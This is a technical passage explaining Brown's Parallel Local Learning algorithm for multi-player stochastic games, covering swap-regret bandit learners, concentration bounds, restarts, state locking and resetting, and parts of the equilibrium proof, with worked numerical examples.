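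Suppose two actions each pay 1 with probability 1/2, whatever anyone does, so neither is ever a mistake. After 100 rounds, one will typically have paid about six points more than the other, and a player who always took the unlucky one will appear to have six points of regret. But the equilibrium condition concerns $\bar\theta$, where this player has no regret.

### A bandit algorithm with low swap regret

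Within a state, Brown's players use an algorithm that Blum and Mansour (2007) gave in *From External to Internal Regret*. It achieves low swap regret by running $N$ copies of a low-external-regret algorithm, one for each action. Copy $i$ limits the player's regret for playing action $i$ instead of another action.

In every round, copy $i$ proposes a distribution $q_i$ over the actions. The player then draws an action from the distribution $p$ that solves

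$$p_j=\sum_{i} p_i\,q_{i,j}\qquad\text{for every action } j.$$

Such a $p$ always exists and is easy to compute, since it is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. Drawing an action from $p$ is equivalent to drawing copy $i$ with probability $p_i$ and letting that copy choose the action.

With full information, the player passes copy $i$ all the rewards, multiplied by $p_i$. The copies' total reward then equals the player's. The best fixed action for copy $i$ gives it the same reward that the best substitute for action $i$ would have given the player, so the player's swap regret is at most the sum of the $N$ external regrets.

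With bandit feedback, the player sees only the reward $b$ of the action $k$ they took, and gives copy $i$ the share $p_i q_{i,k}/p_k$ of it. Suppose copy "red" proposes red with probability 0.9 and copy "blue" proposes red with probability 0.3. The solution is $p=(0.75,\,0.25)$. If the player takes red and earns 0.8, copy "red" receives $0.75\times0.9/0.75=0.9$ of that, or 0.72, and copy "blue" receives the remaining 0.08. A copy may get feedback on actions it would rarely have chosen, so Blum and Mansour need a base algorithm that tolerates this, such as the one Peter Auer and others published in 2002. Each copy divides its reward by the probability with which it proposed the action, so its estimates are right on average.

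Each copy has external regret of order $\sqrt{NT\log N}$ over $T$ rounds, so the swap regret is of order $N\sqrt{NT\log N}$. Dividing by $T$ and setting the result equal to $\epsilon$ gives

$$T=O\!\left(\frac{N^3\log N}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

rounds for an average swap regret of $\epsilon$. For $N=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is $8/0.01=800$ rounds if one leaves out the constant and the logarithm. With 20 actions it is 800,000.

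Brown notes that any algorithm with low swap regret could replace this one, and some have better rates. The algorithm in Ito (2020), *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret*, draws one copy from $p$ in each round, plays the action that copy chooses and gives the feedback only to that copy. This divides the $T$ rounds among the copies, whereas the older scheme's bound counts all $T$ rounds for every copy. The swap regret falls to order $N\sqrt T$ and the number of rounds to $N^2/\epsilon^2$, which is 400 for two actions and 40,000 for twenty when $\epsilon = 0.1$. Ito also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ when there are many actions, so the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to $N$.

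*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this linear growth in $N$ for a fixed $\epsilon$, with a bound of $N(\log N/\epsilon)^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ rounds. The exponent makes the bound useless for small $\epsilon$, which a learner needs in a game of many steps.

### From sampled rewards to expected rewards

The bandit algorithm controls regret on the tables $\theta^1,\dots,\theta^T$ that chance happened to draw. Brown shows that regret on the average table $\bar\theta$ is nearly the same. Fix a player $i$ and a swap function $f$, and let

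$$X_f^t=u_i\big(f(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t,\theta^t\big)-u_i\big(f(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t,\bar\theta\big).$$

This is the part of $f$'s reward in round $t$ that is due to luck. Chance draws $\theta^t$ independently of the actions in that round, so $X_f^t$ has mean zero given everything that happened before. The running total $Y_f^t=X_f^1+\dots+X_f^t$ is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next change is zero whatever its history.

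The players' actions depend on earlier rewards, so the terms need not be independent. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality does not need independence, only that the sum is a martingale and that no single change is too large. Here no change exceeds 1, and the inequality gives

$$\Pr\Big[\,|Y_f^T|\ge \tfrac{\epsilon T}{4}\Big]\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\epsilon^2T}{32}\Big).$$

This covers one swap function that someone named in advance. Swap regret, however, uses whichever function turns out best afterwards, so the bound has to hold for all $N^N$ of them together. If

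$$T\ge\frac{32\,\big(N\ln N+\ln(8/\epsilon)\big)}{\epsilon^2},$$

each function fails with probability at most $\epsilon/(4N^N)$, and the probability that any of them fails is at most $\epsilon/4$. The enormous number of functions does little harm because only its logarithm enters. Twenty actions have about $10^{26}$ swap functions, but $N\ln N$ is only 60.

Outside this failure event, luck changes the average reward of every swap function, and of the function that leaves all actions as they are, by at most $\epsilon/4$. Regret is the difference between two such averages, so it changes by at most $\epsilon/2$. In the failure event it can change by at most 1, which adds at most $\epsilon/4$ to the expectation. Regret on the average table thus exceeds regret on the sampled tables by at most $3\epsilon/4$ in expectation. If the players run the bandit algorithm long enough for an average regret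 of $\epsilon/4$ on the sampled tables, their expected regret on the average table is at most $\epsilon$.

For $N=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the condition on $T$ requires about 18,500 rounds, compared with the 800 above, so the constants matter a great deal. With many actions, the bandit algorithm's own $N^3$ dominates. When $N$ is small compared with $1/\epsilon$, Brown lengthens the run by at most a factor of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. $B(\epsilon,N)$ denotes the run length after this adjustment.

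### Restarts

A bound on expected regret still allows high regret in some runs. If the expected average regret is 0.05, the actual average could exceed 0.1 in nearly half of all runs. To address this, Brown has all players restart their bandit algorithms simultaneously every $B(\epsilon/8,N)$ rounds. Nothing carries over from one run to the next, so the runs are independent samples of the same random process.

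Swap regret over the whole record is at most the sum of the swap regrets of the separate runs, because the best response to the sum is a different swap function for each run, and a single function for the whole record can do no better. The average regret of the record is therefore at most the average over the runs. Each run contributes a number between 0 and 1 with mean at most $\epsilon/2$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent numbers strays from its mean. After

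$$\frac{2\ln(5M/\delta)}{\eta^2}$$

runs, where $M$ is the number of players, the average exceeds its mean by more than $\eta/2$ with probability at most $\delta/(5M)$ for any one player. Adding these probabilities over the players shows that the record is an $(\epsilon/2+\eta/2)$-correlated equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta/5$.

The same runs also give a value estimate. A player's average reward in a run also lies between 0 and 1, so its average over all runs is within $\eta/2$ of its expectation for every player with probability at least $1-2\delta/5$.

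With two players, two actions each, $\epsilon=\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, Brown's formula gives about 1,060 runs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, each run has $8/(0.1/8)^2=51{,}200$ rounds, so the total is about 54 million rounds. The players then have a 0.1-correlated equilibrium with probability at least 99%, and value estimates accurate to 0.05 with probability at least 98%.

The argument needs one repair because Brown uses a bound on the expected gain from whichever swap function is best in each run, while Blum and Mansour's theorem for bandits bounds only the expected gain from each function separately. Suppose function $f$ would have gained 0.1 per round in half of the runs and lost 0.1 in the other half, while $g$ would have done the opposite. Each function's expected gain is zero, but the expected gain from the better one in each run is 0.1 per round. Kontogiannis, Pollatos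 and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, point out this distinction when comparing bounds, and note that the bandit bound of Dagan and colleagues covers the stronger quantity.

Restarts offer a way to keep Blum and Mansour's algorithm. One can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each swap function across the runs and then take the union over all $N^N$ functions and all players. Since $f$ and $g$ in the example average out over many runs, neither gains much on the whole record. The number of runs rises to

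$$\frac{8\,\big(N\ln N+\ln(5M/\delta)\big)}{\eta^2},$$

or about 5,350 in the example. The runs themselves can be shorter. For a function fixed in advance, luck has mean zero, so expected regret is the same on the sampled tables as on the average table, and runs with an expected regret of $\epsilon/2$ suffice. That is 3,200 rounds instead of 51,200. The total falls from 54 million to 17 million rounds, although with 20 actions it would be about three times Brown's figure.

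The regret bound would not require restarts if the bandit algorithm had a guarantee that held with high probability for all swap functions at once. *V-Learning* (2021), which presents another algorithm for stochastic games, includes a bandit algorithm with such a guarantee, and the guarantee allows for noise in the observed rewards.

### The value of a state where everyone is learning

A one-shot game can have many correlated equilibria with different payoffs, so a state's rewards don't determine a single value for it. The players also can't wait for play to settle and then measure their payoffs, because low swap regret constrains the record of play as a whole, and their choices may keep changing from round to round.

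Brown therefore defines the subgame value as what a player can expect to earn, on average, while everyone runs the bandit algorithm $\mathcal B$. At the last step,

$$V_i^{\mathcal B}(x,H)=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a^t,\theta^t)\right],$$

where the expectation covers both the random rewards and the random choices of all copies of $\mathcal B$. Play inside a run need not converge for this number to exist. Each restart gives a fresh, independent sample of the average reward, and these samples have a common mean.

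Suppose the players in "Bach or Stravinsky", with the payoffs halved to fit between 0 and 1, end up mostly at Bach in half of the runs and mostly at Stravinsky in the other half. Player 1 then averages nearly 1 in half of the runs and nearly 0.5 in the rest. The subgame value is a little below 0.75, because the players sometimes choose different concerts while they learn. A single run doesn't give this value, but the average over a thousand runs does.

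The estimate also applies to the equilibrium that the players will use, because a mediator who draws from the record reproduces the mixture of Bach and Stravinsky that the players measured. Brown shows that, with probability at least $1-2\delta/5$, the estimate is within $\eta$ of the value a player expects from such a draw. Players at earlier steps need this estimate because they have to judge a state by what they will get from the recommended play there.

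### Augmented rewards and backward induction

Before the last step, an action also affects where play goes next. Brown's players account for this by adding the estimated value of the next state to the reward they observe. This gives the augmented reward

$$u_i(a,\theta)+\hat V_i\big(\tau(a,x),\,h+1\big),$$

where $\hat V_i$ is player $i$'s estimate. As long as the estimates stay fixed, the distribution of this number depends only on the joint action. The pair $(x,h)$ is then a game with stochastic rewards like any state at the last step, and the same bounds apply. Its noise is correlated across players because they all move to the same next state, which the definition allows.

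An augmented reward at step $h$ can be as large as $H-h+1$, so the players divide it by that number before passing it to the bandit algorithm. Converting back to actual rewards multiplies any remaining regret by the same factor. With ten steps, a regret of 0.1 in actual rewards at the first step corresponds to 0.01 in scaled rewards, so the bandit algorithm needs 80,000 rounds instead of 800, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

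The subgame value at an earlier pair is the expected average of the augmented rewards. Brown defines it with the exact values of later states and then says that estimates would work equally well, but the two versions can differ widely. Suppose Left and Right are worth 0.50 and 0.51 to player 1, but 0.9 and 0.1 to player 2. An error of 0.02 in player 1's estimates can reverse that player's choice and change player 2's value by 0.8. The guarantee still holds because the players fix the later estimates before they measure the value of the resulting play.

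If the players can sample any state, they can carry out backward induction without knowing the rules. Brown calls this algorithm Backward-Inductive Local Learning (BILL). At each state-step pair, the players run the bandit algorithm with restarts instead of solving for an equilibrium, and their average rewards become the value estimates for the step before. The algorithm outputs a distribution over policies, which is sampled by drawing one joint action independently from each pair's record.

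In the earlier two-step game, Left gives player 1 a reward of 0.3 and leads to state A, while Right gives no reward and leads to B. BILL might estimate player 1's values as 0.49 at A and 0.21 at B, close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.2. The augmented rewards at step 1 are then 0.79 for Left and 0.21 for Right, so the record there is almost entirely Left.

BILL treats each of the $SH$ pairs once. Errors from different steps add up, so each pair has to meet a stricter target than the game as a whole. With this target, the output is an $\epsilon$-EFCE and the running time is still polynomial.

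The polynomial is large even for a small game. With two players, two actions, three states, ten steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, a scaled error of about 0.01 at each pair requires some 10,000 runs of 80,000 rounds. The total over 30 pairs is 24 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, also assume that the learner can sample any state. Their algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium from about $H^4S\sum_i N_i/\epsilon^2$ samples, where $N_i$ is the number of player $i$'s actions and $\epsilon$ bounds the total gain from deviating. In the example the permitted total gain is $0.1\times10=1$, so the formula gives 120,000 samples.

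The weaker equilibrium explains part of the difference, but the restarts alone account for a factor of 10,000 in BILL. Both algorithms avoid sample requirements that grow with the number of joint actions. Li and colleagues explain that a single learner can feasibly sample every action equally often, but several players must use what they have learned to choose which joint actions to sample.

### When only whole trajectories are available

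Without a simulator, the players reach state B only when player 1 goes Right. BILL would need millions of rounds at B before it could start on step 1. But each choice of Right adds about 0.6 to player 1's total regret at step 1, so player 1 can choose it in at most one trajectory in twelve if its average regret there is to be no more than 0.05. Collecting 17 million visits to B would therefore take over 200 million trajectories. If reaching a state at step 10 required nine independent choices, each made in one trajectory in twelve, play would reach it about once in five billion trajectories.

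The players also cannot finish learning a later step before they start on an earlier one, because every trajectory passes through all the steps in order. They have to act at step 1 while their estimates for step 2 are still poor. Suppose they know that A is worth 0.5 to player 1 but start with a guess of 1 for B. Going Right appears to be worth 1 and going Left only 0.8, so player 1 learns to go Right. Halfway through, the estimate for B drops to 0.2 and player 1 switches to Left.

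Player 1 may have had low regret throughout, measured on the augmented rewards used at the time. But Right is now the recommended action in half of the record, and under the final estimates Player 1 would gain $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ by always going Left. The two halves come from different games with different average tables, and the argument from sampled to expected rewards requires a single table. To obtain an equilibrium at step 1, the players would have to discard the first half of the record, which contains almost all of the visits to B.

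## How the algorithm locks and resets states

Players who can only play whole trajectories have to act at early steps before they know the value of later states, and they collect little data about states that look bad. Earlier algorithms for a single agent address the shortage of data by counting visits to each state. They treat a state as attractive enough to draw play there until it has had enough visits, and then rely on their observations of it. Parallel Local Learning applies this idea to values that depend on what several players do, so it also needs a way to withdraw an estimate.

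### Known states in E3 and R-max

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, call a state "known" once an agent has tried every action there a set number of times. Their algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), is for a single agent in a Markov decision process with unknown rewards and transitions. At a state not yet known, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. The required number of tries is large enough to bring the observed frequencies close to the true transition probabilities, but polynomial in the number of states, the planning horizon and $1/\epsilon$.

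E3 plans with a reduced model that contains the known states and one extra state standing for all the others. It computes an exploitation policy, which maximizes reward with the extra state's reward set to zero, and an exploration policy, which heads for the extra state because the reward is set to zero everywhere else. Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of these policies is always useful. If the best policy for the real process nearly always stays among the known states, the exploitation policy is almost as good. Otherwise, the agent can follow the exploration policy to an unknown state and gather data about it. Each state needs only a fixed number of visits to become known, so exploration ends after polynomially many steps.

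*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces the two computations with one, so the agent never has to choose between exploring and exploiting. Its model treats every unknown action as giving the highest possible reward and leading to a fictitious state that gives this reward forever. The agent follows the best policy for the model and computes a new one whenever another action becomes known. If the policy leads to an unknown action, the agent learns something. Otherwise the agent stays where the model is accurate and earns roughly what the model predicts. Because the model is optimistic, this is at least roughly as much as the best policy would earn in the real process.

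R-max also works in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, where an opponent may try to keep the agent away from unfamiliar states. This does not help the opponent, because the agent then receives the reward that the model predicts in the states it knows. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubt that E3 extends to such games, because an opponent might be able to prevent the agent from learning anything when it decides to explore.

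### What the players count

The amount of data these algorithms need depends on what they count. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) adapts R-max to tasks whose rewards depend on past events, such as a task where opening a door earns a reward only if the agent has already picked up a key. The adapted algorithm counts the agent's moves separately from its progress on the task, whereas R-max counts every combination of the two. In the experiments, counting them separately reduced the number of samples needed for learning by a factor of ten to a hundred.

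In a game, R-max needs a counter for every joint action at every state. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) learn two-player games with a central program that picks both players' actions and steers play towards joint actions that have been played too rarely. Their bound on the number of trajectories grows in proportion to the number of joint actions. Brown rules out learning the game itself when there are many players, because there are too many joint actions. In Parallel Local Learning, the players keep only one counter for each pair $(x,h)$ and learn the pair's value to them.

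Unlike transition probabilities, however, values can change as the players learn. The probability that a joint action leads to state B doesn't depend on how anyone plays, so an action that R-max has marked as known stays known. The value of a pair depends on what the players do there, which depends on what they expect from later states. If an estimate at step 5 changes, the values learned at step 4 may be wrong, even if they are based on many visits.

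### The algorithm

Before the first trajectory, every player $i$ sets up a bandit learner, a counter at zero and a value estimate for each of the $SH$ pairs. The estimate starts at its optimistic value,

$$\hat V_i(x,h)=H-h+1,$$

which is the most that anyone could earn from step $h$ to the end. In a game of ten steps, it is 10 at the first step and 1 at the last. The players then repeat the following procedure, which makes up one epoch:

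1. They play $L$ trajectories with all value estimates held fixed. At each pair that play reaches, every player's learner for that pair chooses an action, and the counter goes up by one. The learner then receives the augmented reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:
$$\frac{u_i(a,\theta)+\hat V_i(x',h+1)}{H-h+1},$$
where $x'$ is the next state and the estimate after the last step is zero. Learners at other pairs do nothing.
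2. The players check which unlocked pairs have reached the locking threshold of $16H^2WB/\epsilon$ visits during the epoch. If there are none, the algorithm ends.
3. Otherwise they find the latest step $h$ with such a pair and lock all the newly qualified pairs at that step. Each player's estimate for a locked pair becomes their average augmented reward over the visits that filled the counter, converted back to the original scale.
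4. They reset all pairs at steps before $h$. The learners start afresh, the counters return to zero and the estimates return to their optimistic values, even at pairs that were locked.

Locking only the latest step keeps provisional values out of the estimates. Every trajectory passes through step 1, so some pair there reaches the threshold in the first epoch. But its augmented rewards still include the optimistic value of the next state, and an estimate made from them would carry that error back to any earlier step.

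The resets ensure that each pair's record comes from a single one-shot game, as the analysis of a single state requires. Whenever an estimate at step $h+1$ changes, the players discard all records from step $h$ and earlier. They keep the records from step $h+1$ onward because the change does not affect the rewards there. This lets visits to a rarely reached pair accumulate over several epochs.

If players instead updated their estimates after every visit, as many learning algorithms do, the learners at earlier steps would face a game that kept changing.

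The optimistic values also differ from R-max's in a way that suits games with many players. R-max's model gives the agent the maximum and the opponent nothing for an unknown entry, while in Parallel Local Learning every player assigns the maximum to an unlocked pair, even if they cannot all earn it. At state A in the two-step game, both players start with an estimate of 1, although only one of them can win the prize. No player then expects more from any other state at that step, so only immediate rewards can give a player a reason to steer play elsewhere.

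### The threshold and the length of an epoch

$B$ is the number of rounds in one run of the bandit algorithm, after which the learners at the pair restart. Brown sets it to $B(\epsilon/16H,N)$, the run length needed for an average regret of $\epsilon/16H$ in scaled rewards. With Blum and Mansour's algorithm, this is of order $H^2N^3\log N/\epsilon^2$.

$W$ is the number of runs in a block that is long enough for reliable averages. It is the larger of two numbers:

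$$W=\max\!\left(\frac{128\,S^4H^6\ln(2S/\delta')}{\epsilon^2},\;\frac{512\,H^4\ln(5M/\delta')}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The first, which is usually much larger, ensures that play moves from the pair to each next state about as often as expected, because this determines how many visits later pairs receive. The second comes from the formula for a single state, $2\ln(5M/\delta')/\eta^2$, with $\eta=\epsilon/16H^2$, and ensures accurate values and low regret. The failure probability $\delta'$ must be small enough to cover every block in every epoch. The number of epochs may be exponential in $H$, but only the logarithm of $1/\delta'$ matters, so this adds roughly one more factor of $H$.

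The threshold of $16H^2WB/\epsilon$ visits is $16H^2/\epsilon$ blocks. A single block would give a good estimate, but the players' last block at a pair may be unfinished when the algorithm ends, and the guarantee doesn't cover unfinished blocks. With this many complete blocks, even the worst possible play in the unfinished one adds at most $\epsilon/16H^2$ to the average regret in scaled rewards.

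For the length of an epoch, Brown requires

$$L\ge\max\!\left(\frac{64\,S^2H^3WB}{\epsilon},\;\frac{256\,SH^4WB}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The first number keeps unfinished blocks to a small share of the epoch. The second is $16SH^2/\epsilon$ times the threshold, so a pair can qualify within one epoch if play reaches it in at least one of every $16SH^2/\epsilon$ trajectories. At each step, the $L$ trajectories are spread over at most $S$ pairs, so at least one pair gets far more visits than the threshold. The algorithm therefore cannot end until every step has a locked pair, which takes at least $H$ epochs because pairs lock at only one step per epoch.

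These numbers are far too large for practical use. For the two-step game, with three states, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is about $10^{18}$ visits and an epoch has about $2\times10^{21}$ trajectories, even without the constant and the logarithm in $B$.

### Play continues at locked pairs

Locking a pair fixes only each player's estimate of its value, which the player uses at the previous step. The players' learners at the locked pair keep choosing actions, receiving rewards and restarting every $B$ rounds, and the record of joint actions keeps growing.

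Freezing play as well would make the estimate wrong. In the earlier "Bach or Stravinsky" example, player 1's value of a little below 0.75 is an average over runs that end at different concerts. If both players repeated the final actions of their latest run, player 1 would earn either 1 or 0.5 in every later visit. At an earlier step, frozen actions could also change which states the players reach next and leave some later pairs with few visits. The players reproduce the mixture of outcomes they measured by continuing to learn and restart.

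### Synchronisation and output

The players don't have to tell each other when a pair locks. They all see the state at every step, so their counters always match. They also use the same threshold, because it depends only on $M$, $N$, $S$, $H$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, which they all know from the start. At the end of an epoch, each player therefore finds the same newly qualified pairs and resets the same earlier steps. Their learners at a pair also restart together, since they have all played the same number of rounds there.

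Each player's rewards and value estimates remain private. In the two-step game, the first state is worth 0.8 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2, and neither needs to know the other's number. The players must agree on the algorithm and its settings before they start. A player with a different threshold would change their estimates while the others were still recording play, so the others' records would mix play from different games.

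The algorithm builds its output from the records it holds at the end. Let $D(x,h)$ be the uniform distribution over all joint actions the players have taken at $(x,h)$ since that pair's last reset. A policy profile sampled from the output distribution $D$ consists of one joint action drawn independently from each $D(x,h)$. If play has not reached a pair since its last reset, its record is empty and the choice of actions is arbitrary. Brown proves that $D$ is an $\epsilon$-EFCE with probability at least $1-\delta$.

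No player needs a complete record. Each can keep a list of their own actions at every pair, in the same order as everyone else's, so that the shared random numbers select the same visit for all players.

### The two-step game, epoch by epoch

In the two-step game, player 1 chooses between Left, which gives a reward of 0.3 and leads to A (value 0.5), and Right, which gives no reward and leads to B (value 0.2). Suppose an epoch has 10,000 trajectories and a pair locks after 1,000 visits. These numbers and the visit counts below are illustrative, and the theorem's constants are different. The values are player 1's, rounded to one decimal.

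| Epoch | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Left appears worth | Right appears worth | Visits to A | Visits to B | What locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 9,600 | 400 | A at 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 600 | 9,400 | B at 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9,800 | 200 | First state at 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9,800 | 200 | Nothing |

In epoch 1, A and B both have the optimistic value 1, so player 1 mostly goes Left for the immediate reward of 0.3. The first state and A both reach 1,000 visits, but only A locks, because it belongs to the later step. If the first state had also locked, its estimate would have been about 1.3 instead of 0.8. The players reset the first state but keep B's 400 visits.

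In epoch 2, Left appears to be worth only 0.8, while Right still appears to be worth 1. Player 1's learner restarts and soon chooses Right more often, which brings B another 9,400 visits. B locks at 0.2, based on the 400 visits from epoch 1 and the first 600 from epoch 2. The players reset the first state again, which removes all these choices of Right from its record.

By epoch 3, player 1 has good estimates for both A and B and mostly goes Left. The first state then locks at about 0.8, with no earlier step to reset. In epoch 4, no further pair reaches the threshold, so the algorithm ends.

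The record at the first state now contains the 20,000 joint actions from epochs 3 and 4, and player 1 went Right in 400 of them. Player 1 would gain $0.02\times0.6=0.012$ by always going Left. In the full history of 40,000 trajectories, player 1 went Right 10,200 times, so the same deviation would gain about 0.15. The players never reset A and B, so the records at those states include all four epochs, with 29,800 and 10,200 entries.

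The optimistic initial estimates made player 1 explore. If the estimates had started at zero, Right would have looked worthless throughout, and the algorithm could have ended without locking B. That would have been harmless here because B is a poor state. But if B had been worth 0.9 to player 1, the algorithm would have recommended Left even though Right was better.

The theorem's constants would make the run shorter in this example. Under them, a pair can lock if play reaches it in one of every 1,920 trajectories. B received 400 of 10,000 visits in epoch 1, so A and B would have locked together.

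No locked pair became unlocked in this run, but that can happen if the reward for Left is 0.6 instead of 0.3. Once A locks at 0.5, Left appears to be worth 1.1, compared with 1 for Right. Suppose B has only 700 visits after epoch 2. The first state then locks while B still has its optimistic value. If B reaches 1,200 visits in epoch 3, it locks at 0.2 and the first state becomes unlocked. The first state needs another 1,000 visits in epoch 4 before it can lock again, and the algorithm ends after epoch 5.

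If B instead reaches only 900 visits in epoch 3, no new pair qualifies and the algorithm ends with B unlocked. B's true value is still uncertain, but player 1 has no reason to go there, because even a reward of 1 at B would be less than the 1.1 from Left.

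## Why locking preserves the equilibrium guarantee

By Brown's main theorem, Parallel Local Learning ends after at most $(S+1)^H+1$ epochs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ its output distribution $D$ is an $\epsilon$-EFCE. Some pairs may still be unlocked when it ends. Their estimates remain at the optimistic starting values, which can be wrong by the whole remaining reward, and the estimates at earlier locked pairs include these values. The proof must show that no player can exploit these errors.

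The proof compares the real game with an imaginary one, in which a trajectory that reaches an unlocked pair $(x,h)$ ends there and every player receives a reward of $H-h+1$. The players' estimates are accurate for the imaginary game, so backward induction shows that $D$ is an approximate equilibrium of it. The two games differ only at unlocked pairs, which $D$ rarely reaches. Brown introduces this comparison as an assumption about rewards. Daskalakis and colleagues construct the imaginary game explicitly for their own algorithm. In their construction, play moves from poorly visited pairs to a state where every player receives a reward of 1 at every later step.

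### Every record comes from a single game

Because of the resets, the final record at a pair $(x,h)$ contains only play under the final estimates for step $h+1$, so the single-state regret bound applies to that record.

Play at earlier steps may change while the record grows, but this affects only when trajectories reach $(x,h)$, not what happens there. One can imagine that each pair has its own list of random numbers, drawn in advance, and that the players use the next entries at each visit. The outcome of the thousandth visit is then the same whether it falls in epoch 2 or epoch 5, so the players can keep their records at later steps when they reset earlier ones.

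Without resets, the regret bound would fail by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose that during a fraction $\varphi$ of the record, the estimates for the next step were too high by amounts between 0 and $\Delta$. In one visit, a swap function $f$ gains

$$u_i(f(a_i),a_{-i},\theta)+\hat V_i(x'_f,h+1)-u_i(a,\theta)-\hat V_i(x',h+1)$$

over obedience, where $x'_f$ is the next state after the substitute action and $x'$ the next state after the recommended one. Correcting the estimates can raise this gain by up to $\Delta$, if $x'$ was overrated and $x'_f$ was not. The average regret can therefore rise by $\varphi\Delta$. In the four-epoch run of the two-step game, the estimate for B was too high by 0.8 for half of the 40,000 trajectories, so the bound would have become worse by 0.4. The actual gain from always going Left, measured on the full history, was about 0.15. With $\epsilon=0.1$,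 the proof allows a regret of only about 0.03 at that pair.

Resetting only after large changes would keep $\varphi\Delta$ small, but it would not protect the value estimates. Even a small change in player 1's estimates can reverse player 1's choice, as in the earlier example with values of 0.50 and 0.51. Player 2's locked estimate would then be based on play that no longer occurs.

### What a block of visits measures

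A block consists of $W$ independent runs of the bandit algorithm, each with $B$ rounds that depend on one another. If the players settle on a joint action that leads to state A in half of the runs and to state B in the other half, a whole run gives about as much information about transitions as one coin toss. The accuracy of the transition estimates therefore depends on the number of runs, not their length.

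From the analysis of a single state, a complete block has swap regret of at most $\epsilon/4H+\epsilon/32H^2$ in scaled rewards, and its average reward is within $\epsilon/16H^2$ of what the recorded joint actions earn on average. The block must also give reliable transition frequencies. Let $p_{\hat V}(x';x,h)$ be the expected share of visits to $(x,h)$ that continue to $x'$ when everyone runs the bandit algorithm under the estimates $\hat V$. The actual share in each run is a number between 0 and 1 with this mean, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the share over $W$ runs is off by $2\epsilon'/S$ or more:

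$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{8W(\epsilon')^2}{S^2}\Big).$$

Brown sets $\epsilon'=\epsilon/32SH^3$ and makes $W$ large enough that each next state's share has probability at most $\delta'/S$ of being inaccurate. All $S$ shares are therefore accurate with probability at least $1-\delta'$. When they are, their total variation distance from $p_{\hat V}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is at most $\epsilon'$.

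This result concerns the transitions that occurred during learning, whose frequencies determine which pairs lock. When the players later use the output, they repeat recorded joint actions, but chance draws new transitions, and these determine where the output leads. If a record has 1,000 entries that each lead to A with probability 1/2, play may have reached A 520 times during learning, but a new draw from the record still leads there with probability 1/2. Lemma 8 shows that the transition probabilities under new draws are also within $\epsilon/32SH^3$ of $p_{\hat V}$. For each run, the probability of moving to $x'$, averaged over the recorded joint actions, has mean $p_{\hat V}(x';x,h)$, so the same inequality applies.

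Brown allows a failure probability of $\delta/3$ each for the observed transitions, the new draws, and the regrets and values. The formula for $\delta'$ divides this probability among all blocks in all epochs. The formula has $4H^7/\epsilon$ where the calculation gives $4H/\epsilon$, but this only makes $\delta'$ smaller than necessary and the blocks slightly longer.

The regret bound for a block depends on the step in the single-state analysis that needed a repair. With the repair, $W$ must be at least

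$$\frac{2048\,H^4\big(N\ln N+\ln(5M/\delta')\big)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The transition requirement, which grows as $S^4H^6$, is usually larger than this. If there are so many actions that it is not, the players can use a larger $W$, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

### Pairs that play often reaches will lock

Errors in transition probabilities add up over the steps of a trajectory. Let $q_{\hat V}(x,h)$ be the probability of reaching $(x,h)$ if every transition follows $p_{\hat V}$. Lemma 6 compares any two such systems, one with transition probabilities $p$ and visit probabilities $q$, the other with $\hat p$ and $\hat q$. If $d_h$ is the total variation distance between $q$ and $\hat q$ at step $h$, then

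$$d_{h+1}\;\le\;d_h+\sum_{x'}q(x',h)\,d_{TV}\big(p(\cdot\,;x',h),\,\hat p(\cdot\,;x',h)\big).$$

The proof splits each difference $qp-\hat q\hat p$ into $q(p-\hat p)+(q-\hat q)\hat p$ and sums the two parts. The printed lemma has the distance at step $h+1$ on both sides, which makes it true but useless, but the printed proof derives the version above.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove a similar result for R-max by replacing the real transitions with estimated ones, one step at a time. Their proof requires accurate transition probabilities at every state. But Lemma 6 weights each pair's error by how often play reaches the pair, so it allows arbitrarily large errors at rarely reached pairs. Parallel Local Learning needs this because unlocked pairs may have very little data.

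Within an epoch, complete blocks add at most $\epsilon/32SH^3$ at each step to the distance between the observed visit frequencies and $q_{\hat V}$. Each pair may also have one unfinished block at the start of the epoch and one at the end. These make up at most $2SWB$ of the $L$ visits at each step, and the minimum epoch length keeps this share below $\epsilon/32SH^3$ too. The distance therefore grows by at most $\epsilon/16SH^3$ per step, or $\epsilon/16SH^2$ over the whole horizon. The initial states are random, so their frequencies also fluctuate around $p_0$. Brown doesn't mention this, but the induction leaves room for it at step 1, and an epoch has far more trajectories than are needed to keep the fluctuation that small.

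If $q_{\hat V}(x,h)\ge\epsilon/8SH^2$, the pair $(x,h)$ therefore receives at least

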